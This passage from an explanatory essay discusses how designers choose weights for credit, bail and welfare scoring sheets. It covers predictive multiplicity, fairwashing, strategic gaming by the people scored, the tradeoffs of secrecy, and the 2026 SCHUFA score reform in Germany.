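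An earlier version of that rule had five items and added 3 points for unstable housing and up to 2 for the type of defense attorney. Jung and colleagues thought the housing item might be accurate but could hurt poorer defendants. After talking with experts at their partner prosecutor's office, they kept only the two items that people generally accept in bail decisions. This was an understandable policy decision, but the data allowed it rather than required it, and the experts who advised on it worked for one side in every bail hearing.

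Designers who give every item the same weight can still make one measurement count for more by listing it twice. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) build medical checklists on which every item counts one point. A language model proposes the items, and ordinary software tests them on patient data. One of their checklists, for patients with cystic fibrosis, gives a point if a measure of lung function is at or below 50 percent of its expected value and another if it is at or below 30 percent, so a patient at 28 percent gets both.

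### Counting the people whose result depends on the choice

An analyst can also use these search programs to look for a sheet that is almost as accurate as the best one but disagrees with it as often as possible. Statisticians call the nearly best models the Rashomon set. If the best model's error rate is R, the set contains every model of the chosen type with an error rate of at most R + ε, where ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set reach different conclusions about the same person.

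*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much predictions vary across a set of similarly accurate models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the agency switched to any single other model in the set.

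"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" illustrates the difference between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 people and two yes-or-no questions. Each combination of answers applies to 25 people, and the outcome occurs only in those with exactly one "yes." No points sheet can capture that pattern, and the best four sheets each get a different group of 25 wrong. All four are 75 percent accurate, yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 percent. Ambiguity is 100 percent because nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

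Real data are less extreme. Marx and colleagues used records of people whom COMPAS had scored and fitted their own weighted sums to predict re-arrest. The best one was wrong about 33 percent of the time. Switching to another model with at most one percentage point more error could change up to 17 percent of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one such model (the ambiguity). Across eight sets of American criminal justice data, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the data on violent re-arrest, it was 73 percent for Black defendants and 37 percent for white defendants.

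Comparing the printed weights by eye is a poor way to tell which models will make different predictions. One of their models added half a point for being 25 or younger, and another added 10.3 points on the same overall scale. The two had identical error rates and made the same predictions on the held-out test cases. A third model added 7.7 points for youth and was only about one percentage point less accurate, but 15 percent of its test predictions were different.

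Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on how often two models can disagree. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two models' errors added together. If the best model has an error rate of R and the other model's error rate is at most ε higher, they can disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. With an error rate of 33 percent and a tolerance of 1 percent, the limit is 67 percent, far more than the 17 percent that Marx and colleagues found. If the best model were wrong only 5 percent of the time, the limit would be 11 percent. The person who sets the weights has the most freedom where prediction is poor, as it is for reoffending.

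### Newer evidence from Catalonia

Singh and Castillo found much more agreement. They studied RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and built replacements for it from 17,542 releases. They used SLIM to find accurate sheets and then, staying within one percentage point of the best, searched for sheets whose error rates differed less by age, sex and nationality. The resulting 78 sheets had widely varying weights. Two sheets picked at random gave the same answer for 91 percent of people, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same answer from all 78. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

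This is evidence against the idea that a weight-setter can do almost anything, but it's closer to Marx and colleagues' result than it looks. About 30 percent of the people in the Catalan data got a different answer from at least one of the 78 sheets, a measure more like the 44 percent ambiguity in the COMPAS data. The 91 percent describes two sheets picked at random, and a designer trying to please a client doesn't pick at random. Singh and Castillo were also looking for fair sheets, and a search for sheets that disagreed might well have found more disagreement.

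They suggest that their own restrictions explain some of the agreement. None of their weights could be negative, so a worse record could never lower a prisoner's risk score, and all 78 sheets had to treat groups about equally well. Lending has similar restrictions. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the law effectively requires estimated risk to rise as risk factors get worse. Rules like these narrow the weight-setter's choice but don't determine which weights to use.

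However, most of these measurements understate the choice because they hold the data and the list of items fixed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) treats the choice of dataset as a separate source of conflicting predictions, and finds that an analysis has to include both the data and the model to capture the conflicts properly. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance, ε, depends on the application. A designer who wants to appear to have had no alternatives can set it close to zero. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of conflict varied considerably with the accuracy measure used to define a "good" model.

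### Hiding a bias or reducing one

A lender that wants fewer young customers can leave age off the scoring sheet. Like the consulting firm that favored its clients' customers, it can instead give extra weight to credit history and truthfully say that credit history predicts repayment.

In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word "fairwashing" for a related trick, in which a company with an unfair black-box model looks for a simple, fair-seeming model to present as its explanation. A published scorecard that really does make the decisions isn't fairwashing in this strict sense, because there is no hidden model behind it. But fairwashing and choosing a scorecard's weights for appearances are both possible because many models fit about equally well. Marx and colleagues point out that when equally good models disagree about a loan applicant, they can also support contradictory explanations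 of her refusal. A lender could then give whichever explanation sounds best.

A well-meaning designer can use the same freedom to reduce a bias. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that if an equally accurate model treats groups more equally, a developer has little excuse for using the less equal one. They also warned of a danger that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes as a "crisis of justifiability." If one model rejects a person whom an equally accurate one would accept, that person has some reason to ask why the first should be used.

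Singh and Castillo's search illustrates the constructive use, though the gain may be smaller than it first appears. Their program minimized the largest gap in error rates between any two groups while keeping the overall error rate within one point of the best. On releases from 2019, which the program had not seen, that gap was 5 percentage points. The ordinary SLIM sheets already had gaps averaging about 6 points on those releases, although their gaps were much larger on the data used to fit them.

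A goal such as fairness doesn't always settle the choice either. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among equally accurate models for the COMPAS data by picking the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between Black defendants and everyone else. They still had 102 models within one percentage point of the best on that measure.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 sheets gives him. Compared with an ordinary SLIM sheet, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43 to 28 percent but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 percent. The designer could no longer choose one sheet over another to get a particular result, but would still decide which sheets go into the pool. Each sheet added can only lower people's scores.

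### What the finished sheet leaves out

Since the finished sheet doesn't reveal why someone chose it, readers would need a list of the sheets the designer could have used. Suppose the lender compared four, each with a cut-off that approves 55 percent of all applicants, a quarter of whom are under 30. The figures are invented:

| Weights | Past loans classified correctly | Under-30s approved | Others approved |
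|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 74.2 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 3, 1, 1 | 74.0 percent | 46 percent | 58 percent |
| 2, 2, 1 | 73.9 percent | 34 percent | 62 percent |
| 4, 1, 0 | 73.8 percent | 52 percent | 56 percent |

If the lender publishes only "3, 2, 1," the public can at most discover a 20-point gap between younger and older applicants, and the lender can attribute that gap to the data. If it publishes the whole table, anyone can see that giving up 0.4 percentage points of accuracy would have cut the gap to 4 points. The lender may still have a good reason for its choice, but it now has to give that reason. Choosing 2, 2, 1 would have been harder to justify, because those weights are both less accurate than 3, 2, 1 and worse for young applicants.

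The list would not prove what the lender intended, and it would include only the alternatives the lender's search found. Marx and colleagues repeated their COMPAS analysis as an ordinary analyst might, by running 1,100 regressions with different settings. They found an ambiguity of 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent, compared with 44 and 17 percent from the full search. A lender could run the ordinary search in good faith and report that it found no fairer alternative, even though many existed. So any duty to publish alternatives would have to specify how thoroughly the designer must search.

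### Choices that accuracy cannot test

All of these comparisons use a fixed target. An accuracy test can show which sheet best predicts three missed payments, but not whether three is the right number for defining default. Hand uses this example, and suggests that four months in arrears might be a more useful definition if economic conditions changed. Each definition would have its own most accurate sheet, and comparing the sheets' error rates would not show which to use, because the errors are in predicting different outcomes.

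Choosing a target for reoffending is harder still. RisCanvi counts people as reoffenders if they return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo point out that someone may return to prison for a crime committed before the earlier sentence, which isn't reoffending. They needed several rounds of corrections from sentencing specialists to turn the legal definition into a program. Systems that use re-arrest avoid this work but also count people who are arrested but not convicted.

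Accuracy can't determine the cut-off either, as the Pennsylvania Commission's figures showed. Under Jung and colleagues' two-item bail rule, a defendant scores 3 if he is under 21 and has never missed court, if he is between 31 and 50 and has missed one date, or if he is over 50 and has missed at least two. Their example cut-off releases all three kinds of defendant. About 20 percent of released defendants with this score missed a court date, and someone has to decide whether that risk justifies setting bail. Hand notes that most studies comparing prediction methods avoid the issue by treating both kinds of error as equally bad, which he considers arbitrary and rarely right.

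Sometimes there is no measurable target, and people have to set the weights by deciding what they care about. Dawes describes how Denver's police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and met opposition from civil liberties and minority groups. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers cared about whether it stopped an attacker from firing back, how badly it was likely to injure the person it hit, and how much danger it posed to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. Dawes adds in a footnote that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and safety and better on one of them. Any sensible weights would have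 picked one of those eight, but the ballistics ratings alone could not determine which.

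## Gaming by the people scored, and secrecy as the answer to it

A lender that publishes its weights shows regulators and critics how it decides, but it also shows applicants which facts to change. This is the main argument for keeping weights secret. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives it as the reason FICO does not release its exact credit-scoring formula.

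Gaming is manipulation by the person scored, who changes or misreports facts to gain points without becoming more eligible. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better, so the school could count books. Once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the count would stop predicting how well applicants do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal.

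If gaming does serious damage, the public may have to accept not seeing what the weight-setter has done. But if gaming is rare, or secrecy doesn't prevent it, secrecy mostly protects the weight-setter.

### The strategic classification model

Hardt and colleagues treat scoring as a game with two moves. The designer announces a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their facts, at a cost. The designer knows what changes cost, so she can work out how people would respond to any rule and choose the one that results in the fewest mistakes after they respond. A mistake is treating someone differently from how their original facts deserve. Acceptance is worth 1 to a person and refusal −1, so a person gains 2 by going from refusal to acceptance and changes their facts only if that costs less than 2.

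The hypothetical lender with a cut-off of 40 can serve as an example in dollars. Suppose that everyone with an honest total of 40 or more would repay and nobody else would. A loan is worth $250 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $50 to fake. An applicant will buy up to four points, because a fifth would use up the whole gain. If ten applicants have each possible total, the results are:

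| Announced cut-off | Honest totals of those who buy points | Bad loans | Spent on faking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 to 39 | 40 | $5,000 |
| 44 | 40 to 43 | 0 | $5,000 |

The lender avoids every bad loan by announcing a cut-off of 44. But applicants still spend $5,000, and the people paying are now those who deserved a loan anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, where a designer raises a cut-off from 50 to 52 and qualified people at 50 and 51 have to pay to raise their scores.

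This solution works only because everyone faces the same cost. Suppose half the applicants can fake a point for $25, perhaps because they have relatives who will vouch for them. They can afford to fake nine points, so the lender would need a cut-off of 49 to keep out the bad risks among them. Applicants who pay $50 a point can reach 49 only from 45, so the lender would turn away those with honest totals of 40 to 44, all of whom would have repaid. No single cut-off sorts both groups correctly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds such differences between groups to the model.

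The weight-setter can also justify a number as an allowance for gaming, which outsiders can't easily check. Someone who reads "44" on a published sheet can't tell whether the lender added the extra four points to guard against gaming or because it wants fewer customers.

Finding the best rule is easy in this example but can be hard in general. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends up. They tested it on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard method even when spammers gamed the filter only a little. They also proved that when the cost can take any form, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers a weaker goal, a rule that no small change would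 improve.

### What secrecy does to accuracy

Researchers have measured the effect of secrecy in two opposite ways. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) divides the designer's costs under a public rule by her costs under a secret one, and assumes that people who can't see the rule can't respond to it strategically.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. Borrowers share what they know with friends and read advice online, and in Germany a project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when it is secret and people respond to their best guess at it, minus its error rate when it is public and people respond to the rule itself.

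Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off of 44 secret, even though it raised the cut-off to that level on the assumption that applicants would know it. An applicant with an honest total of 41 guesses that she needs 42, buys one point for $50, and is refused the loan. If she had known the cut-off, she would have bought three points, got the loan, and been a good customer.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a scoring rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who learned about the rule from other applicants' results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few results, and by about 4 when each saw 4,096. Among qualified applicants whom the public rule would have accepted, the secret rule rejected roughly half of those who had seen few results. In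 one simulated case, which used Prosper's records of users' friendships, a woman would have received a loan on her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her friends had been refused, and she was refused too. Secrecy is therefore likely to be hardest on people who know few successful borrowers.

This doesn't show that secrecy always backfires. The simulated lender had, unusually, adjusted its rule for gaming and then hidden it. If it had kept an ordinary rule secret and nobody had guessed it, gaming would not have reduced its accuracy. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the "price of opacity" was negative, meaning that secrecy helped. Once public, the adjusted rule was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who didn't respond to it at all. This result is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish, because it suggests that a lender can do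 so without losing much accuracy if it has a good idea of how hard it is for applicants to change what the rule measures.

Wang and colleagues give a different reason why an organization might gain from publishing its scoring rule. They model a firm that wants to hire talented people and looks at two facts about each applicant. One makes people more productive, as a training course might. The other, perhaps a hobby, is only more common among talented people, and anyone can easily fake it. While the rule is secret, talented applicants benefit from the hobby without knowing it and have less reason to take the course. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone claims the hobby, so it no longer helps the firm identify talent. Talented applicants then have to take the course to stand out. If less talented applicants take it too, the firm can't tell the groups apart, but it can still benefit if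 the course improves everyone's work enough.

In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, the applicants would prefer secrecy, because they have to do the extra training. The argument also holds only if the score includes something worth improving; publishing a weight for time at address, for example, wouldn't make anyone better at repaying loans.

### Four conditions for harmful gaming

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives studying harder, retaking exams and paying for tutoring as examples of how people respond to an admissions rule. Some of these responses make them better students. Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out this improvement, because the correct decision about each person in the model depends on their original facts.

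Cofone and Strandburg count a response as gaming only if it makes someone look more eligible than they are. A job applicant who lies about her experience is gaming. If she takes a course in software that the job requires, she is improving her eligibility, and if she removes signs of her sex from her résumé because the program wrongly marks women down, she is correcting its error. They argue that publishing how a fact is used in a decision can cause serious gaming only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to two items from the lender's scorecard and one common in sentencing.

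| Condition | Payment record | Time at address | Prior convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is a loose proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know | Only slightly | Yes | To some extent |
| The person can change it | Only from now on | Yes, by lying | No |
| Changing it is cheap | No, it means paying bills | Yes, unless the lender checks | – |
| Changing it brings no real gain in eligibility | Usually false | True | – |

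Time at address is the only one of these that meets all four conditions. The applicant whom the lender refused with 36 points could get a loan by claiming six years at her address instead of two. The lender could guard against this by asking for an old utility bill, which would work whether or not the weights were public.

A payment record is less clear-cut. Someone could borrow from a relative to pay her bills on time just before applying. But the lender looks at two years of payments, and a person who keeps that up for two years is not very different from one who pays reliably. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Applicants could easily game a requirement of ten hours of volunteering, but few would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job.

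Cofone and Strandburg list prior criminal record among the facts that people can't game. A defendant who learns that each conviction adds two points can't change the convictions he already has. If knowing the weight keeps him from committing another crime, that isn't gaming. So courts have much less reason than lenders to keep their weights secret.

### Gaming in the field

Governments that can't observe people's incomes often estimate poverty from possessions and living conditions, which gives people a reason to look poorer than they are. In Indonesia, Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto ran a nationwide experiment that added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census used for this purpose. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the question led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent on a follow-up survey. But Banerjee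 and colleagues found no change in television sales, so people seem to have hidden their televisions from interviewers rather than gone without them.

*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a cash program in Georgia that pays less to households with higher scores. The largest drop comes at a score of 65,000, where a family of four loses 120 lari a month (about $40). Families in the study had an average income of 288 lari. A household that disagrees with its score can ask for a new interview after a year, but one that the agency catches giving false information loses its payments for at least another year.

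McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that households' first scores were spread smoothly across the 65,000 line, but an unusual number of their last scores were just below it. About 30 percent of households that first scored just above the line had asked for a new interview, compared with about 10 percent of those just below. Interviews that the agency started showed no such jump. Scoring just above the line led about 12 percent of households to make a request that succeeded in raising their payments.

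To find out how households did it, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared those that had asked for a new interview with those that the agency had chosen to reassess. Households that had asked were more likely to have sold or hidden livestock since their first interview. Their land and the quality of their buildings, which are harder to hide, had not changed in the same way. The successful requests and extra visits cost the government about 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what it had originally paid to households that first scored between 65,000 and 70,000.

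Some of this may not be gaming. A family just above the line has the most to gain from correcting a mistake in its score, so honest appeals would also rise sharply at 65,000. A poor family may also sell a cow because it needs the money. The households that responded to the line were poorer than average for their range of scores, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano describe the behavior as driven by need. The figure of a quarter therefore probably includes some corrected errors.

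Secret weights would not have been much of a defense. McConnell and Millán-Quijano had every fact that went into the scores but not the weights, so the weights do not seem to have been freely available. A household didn't need them to guess that owning fewer cows would make it look poorer. McConnell and Millán-Quijano suggest replacing the large drop in payments with smaller steps, which would reduce the reward for gaming while letting families appeal. (These households acted for themselves, unlike the officials in Colombia who altered other people's scores.)

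In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a designer could make a public rule harder to game. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, the kind of data some digital lenders use to decide whom to lend to. First they paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit at a time, such as making more calls, to learn how hard each was to change. People found it easier to change how many messages they sent than how many they received, and easier to change texts than calls. Then the researchers offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use led the app to predict, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants learned more than others about how the app made its predictions.

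The researchers' method rests on a simple formula. If each further change in a habit costs more than the last, a person who knows the rule will change the habit by

weight ÷ difficulty

and will gain that amount times the weight in points. With a weight of 3 and a difficulty of 1, she changes the habit by 3 and gains 9 points. If the difficulty is 6, she changes it by 0.5 and gains 1.5. Halving a weight cuts the points she gains by gaming to a quarter, so the method reduces the weights on habits that are easy to change and relies more on the others.

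When participants knew the rule, accuracy fell by 23 percent on average for ordinary rules and by about 8 percent for the adjusted rules. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, going from secrecy to full disclosure would reduce accuracy by less than 8 percent. The loss would probably be smaller for an ordinary scorecard, because sending extra texts is much easier than acquiring a long credit history. But a real loan would give people a stronger reason to game the rule than a small reward does.

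Adjusted weights can look strange to someone who knows only the past data. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the most informative fact deserved a weight of 3, but the adjusted rule gave it 0.5 because people could change it easily. The adjusted rule was far less accurate than an ordinary one until people started gaming, and then it was far more accurate. To check the 0.5, an outsider would need to know how hard each fact was to change, as well as how well it predicted the target.

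### Who benefits from secrecy

Even when gaming is a real risk, the people who warn about it may have other reasons for wanting secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who can't fully check its work. Public agencies act for the public, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that lenders and employers do too, to the extent that the law gives them duties such as not discriminating. Disclosure exposes these organizations to lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while most of its benefits go to other people. So even honest organizations are likely to overestimate the danger of gaming and underestimate the value of letting people correct mistakes.

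New York City's school admissions lottery, for example, assigns places by combining priority rules with random numbers. Officials kept the process secret from parents, citing trade secrecy and the risk of gaming. Parents might be able to game the priority rules, but they couldn't game the random numbers.

The trade secrecy argument is often weaker still. It rests mainly on developers needing time to recover what they spent before competitors copy their work. When an agency builds its own scoring system or pays a company to design one, the public has already paid for that work. The argument is stronger when a company develops a product at its own expense and sells it to many customers. Even then, secrecy may protect a scoring system for longer than an ordinary product. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a scoring system produces only separate decisions about thousands of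 people, which outsiders can rarely collect.

Cofone and Strandburg therefore want regulators to start with information that nobody can use to game or copy the system. They would require decision-makers to publish how often they wrongly approve people, how often they wrongly refuse them, and how both rates and the overall results differ between groups. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If a system is 97 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent accurate for another that makes up about a fifth of applicants, its overall error rate is only about 10 percent.

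How much to disclose about a score depends on its errors. A very accurate score is usually hard to game, so there is little reason to hide it. Gaming can't make a very inaccurate score much worse, and the public needs to know why anyone is using it. Most of the difficult cases lie in between. In those cases, a large imbalance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, or in errors between groups, would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure unless the decision-maker could justify the imbalance. Regulators should also check whether the decision-maker's objection to disclosure fits its behavior. Gaming leads to wrongful approvals, so an organization that already tolerates many of them has little reason to object to disclosure because of gaming.

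Further disclosure could give different people different amounts of information. The public could see where the data came from, what the score predicts and which hard-to-change facts it uses. An independent auditor or an expert agency could examine the full model, and a judge in a lawsuit could let the other side's experts see it in confidence. Any of these intermediaries might also serve its own interests; for example, an auditor paid by the lender has a reason to be lenient. Cofone and Strandburg accept that no solution is perfect.

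A lender would struggle to publish complete error rates, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that organizations can estimate the rates, and that regulators can rely on differences in approval rates when no estimate is possible. This is reasonable, but a difference in approval rates is weaker evidence of bad design, since the groups may differ in how often they repay. Error rates also depend on what the score is meant to predict, so a score that predicts re-arrest accurately would have low error rates even if the police arrested one group too often.

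### When the formula is already public

A framework designed to overcome secrecy is less useful against a weight-setter who has published the whole formula. Suppose a lender publishes its weights (3, 2, 1) and its cut-off of 40, having chosen among four sheets of nearly equal accuracy, as in the earlier example. The overall error rate would give nobody a reason to question that choice, though the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants might. A regulator would learn nothing new by ordering the lender to disclose its weights. It would have to ask for the rejected sheets and the lender's reasons for its choice.

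A firm could also use gaming as an excuse for a particular weight. The consulting firm that favored its clients' customers could say that it gave credit history 2 points instead of 1 because a long history is hard to fake, and that might be true. Björkegren and colleagues' experiment shows how a regulator could test such a claim, by measuring how much effort it takes to change each fact and checking whether the weights follow from those measurements. Few regulators would run an experiment that large, but they could at least ask the firm what evidence it had when it chose the weight.

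The firm would have no good reason to refuse. Cofone and Strandburg point out that applicants can't game the choice of target, data or type of model, because the designer alone makes those choices. Applicants also couldn't raise their scores by learning which sheets the firm had rejected.

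## Credit scores and what lenders use beside the published formula

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has replaced a secret credit score with one that people can add up themselves. The private company holds data on more than 68 million people, and banks, landlords and phone companies routinely check its scores before signing a contract. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the new score, introduced on March 17, 2026, uses twelve pieces of data instead of about 250. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

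Under SCHUFA's old arrangement, companies bought one of six industry scores, while consumers saw a seventh, the "basic score," which companies didn't use. In an example from law professor Blasek's *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?* (2025), the basic score is 99.62 percent, while banks see 9955, cooperative banks 9947 and online retailers 9988. People could learn roughly what method SCHUFA used, but not which facts counted or how much.

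### Twelve items and their points

The new score runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA gives points for each item, and the six items in this table account for up to 724 of the 999 points.

| Item | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, if the person has just settled one | 264, if there are none |
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
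| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0, for four or more | 99, for none or one |
| Age of current address | 0, up to seven months | 94, from 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, under six months | 81, from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, under three months | 69, from 20 years |

IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* lists the other six: the age of the most recent credit line, installment loans taken out in the past year, the longest remaining term of any installment loan, "credit status," a mortgage, and whether SCHUFA has verified the person's identity. At most 275 points remain for all six.

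Huertas gives a different list, which includes the consumer's age. This seems to be a mistake. Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says age, origin, sex and name do not enter the score, and Blasek lists age and neighborhood among the criteria that SCHUFA dropped.

The payment item carries the most points. A company can report an unpaid bill as a default if, among other conditions, the customer hasn't disputed it and has had at least two written reminders. SCHUFA then awards points according to how long ago the person paid:

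| Situation | Points | Lost compared with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No default on record | 264 | 0 |
| Paid less than a year ago | 100 | 164 |
| Paid one to two years ago | 135 | 129 |
| Paid at least two years ago | 152 | 112 |
| Not yet paid | No score at all | – |

SCHUFA keeps a settled default on file for three years. A person regains 52 points in small steps over the first two years and the remaining 112 all at once when the entry is deleted. That jump comes from the deletion rule rather than a sudden change in the person's reliability, so anyone who wanted to change how long a default hurts people would have to consider that rule as well as the points.

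While a defaulted debt remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies about the default, so the published points don't apply to the people in the most financial trouble.

Under the point system, someone who has just settled a default can also outscore someone who has never missed a payment. A woman with no missed payments who moved to Germany two months ago and has just opened her first bank account and credit card gets 264 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 264 points for payment record, address, card and bank contract. A man who settled a default last month, but has spent twenty years at the same address and with the same bank and has had a credit card for fifteen, gets 100 + 94 + 81 + 69 = 344, which is 80 more. Other items could change the gap, since a debt collector's inquiry lowers the score for a year and her new accounts lower hers too. A reader who saw that payment defaults carry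 the most points would probably have expected her to score higher, though the ranking may be right as a prediction.

The three items that reward long histories are worth up to 244 points in total. SCHUFA has removed age from the sheet, but a 22-year-old cannot have had a credit card for fifteen years. The hypothetical lender that wanted fewer young customers could also reward long credit histories, but there is no evidence that SCHUFA had that aim. Huertas reports SCHUFA's view that the new score may particularly help younger people, because it rises faster when they pay reliably. This is compatible with rewarding long histories, since a young person's score can start low and then improve quickly.

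### Where the points come from

SCHUFA justifies its items with statistics. It says that people who have recently moved run a higher risk of payment difficulties, so an address earns more points the longer someone has lived there. Similarly, it argues that a credit card shows that a bank trusts its customer, but that only time can show whether she handles the extra obligation responsibly.

These reasons explain why an item is included and whether it raises or lowers the score, but not why twenty years at an address should be worth 94 points rather than 60. To check that, an outsider would need SCHUFA's past cases, its definition of a payment problem and the other sets of points it considered. Blasek gives logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as an example of the methods behind the old scores. She quotes SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz,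 as saying that the company doesn't use complex AI models for the new score because they would be harder to explain. According to Blasek, German rules require scoring to use a scientifically recognized statistical method, and SCHUFA relies on independent experts and discloses its method to the supervisory authority. So some outsiders can examine how the points were derived, but consumers can't.

Blasek asks whether "our statistics say so" merely takes people from one black box into the next. Her example is SCHUFA's rule of counting several inquiries about accounts and cards within 28 days as one. In the version she discussed in 2025, someone who opened three accounts within 28 days would get 82 points for the item, while someone who opened them over three months would get none. The rule sensibly stops people from losing points for comparing offers. But setting the limit at 28 days rather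 than 60 is a choice, and for some people it is worth nearly as many points as twenty years at the same address.

SCHUFA has announced at least one large change of weight. Inquiries used to make up 40 percent of the score it sold to banks, and they now make up around 20 percent, which fits the 216 points that the two inquiry items carry. SCHUFA explains that people shop online more and use comparison websites, which used to trigger an inquiry for every credit card they looked at. The old weight presumably helped to predict defaults, or banks would not have paid for it. The new one reflects changed habits and perhaps also what SCHUFA thinks consumers will accept. Huertas lists SCHUFA's four guiding principles as explainability, transparency, fairness and people's ability to influence their own score. Accuracy is not among them. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that business customers tested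 the new score and found that it still predicts well. If so, the company had some room to choose its weights, as the research on equally accurate weights would suggest.

### Who moved, and who complained

According to SCHUFA's figures, which Huertas reports, 83 percent of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9 percent moved up and 8 percent moved down. The most common fall was from "excellent" to "good." If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, SCHUFA moved about 6.1 million people up and 5.4 million down by changing its formula, without those people having done anything. Those who moved down did not necessarily lose access to credit, since a bank may well lend to both classes on the same terms.

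Members of the Left party in the German parliament took up these unexplained changes in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Willnat, Achelwilm and colleagues, 2026). Among other questions, they asked the government whether it had looked into putting credit scoring under public control.

The national federation of consumer organizations, vzbv, collected complaints that local advice centers received between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) quotes a man with more than 300,000 euros in ready cash and no debts who was angry about his score of 695. Another man lost points because he regularly switched to cheaper providers. A third complained that the requirement to have held a credit card for fifteen years only helps the banks. The federation warns in a footnote that these cases are particularly striking and don't show how common such problems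 are. They also can't show that the new score is worse than the old one, because people who did better under the new one had no reason to visit an advice center.

These complaints do show what people dispute once they can see the points. The man who switched providers knew which behavior had lowered his score and thought it shouldn't count. He could hardly have made that complaint under the old score. The man with 300,000 euros was objecting, perhaps without realizing it, to the choice of data. None of the twelve items records savings, so no change to the points could have helped him.

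Other complaints were about explanations and errors. Some people wrote to SCHUFA with specific questions and got general information back, or no answer. One man wanted to correct the age of his address, and SCHUFA offered to do it only if he sent an official certificate of residence, for which he would have had to pay. Up to 94 points depend on that date. Publishing the points made it easier for him to see what the mistake was costing him, but it didn't get the mistake corrected. (The Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 on when SCHUFA must explain its weighting, and a new scoring statute took effect in November, as Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes.)

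### The scores that consumers don't see

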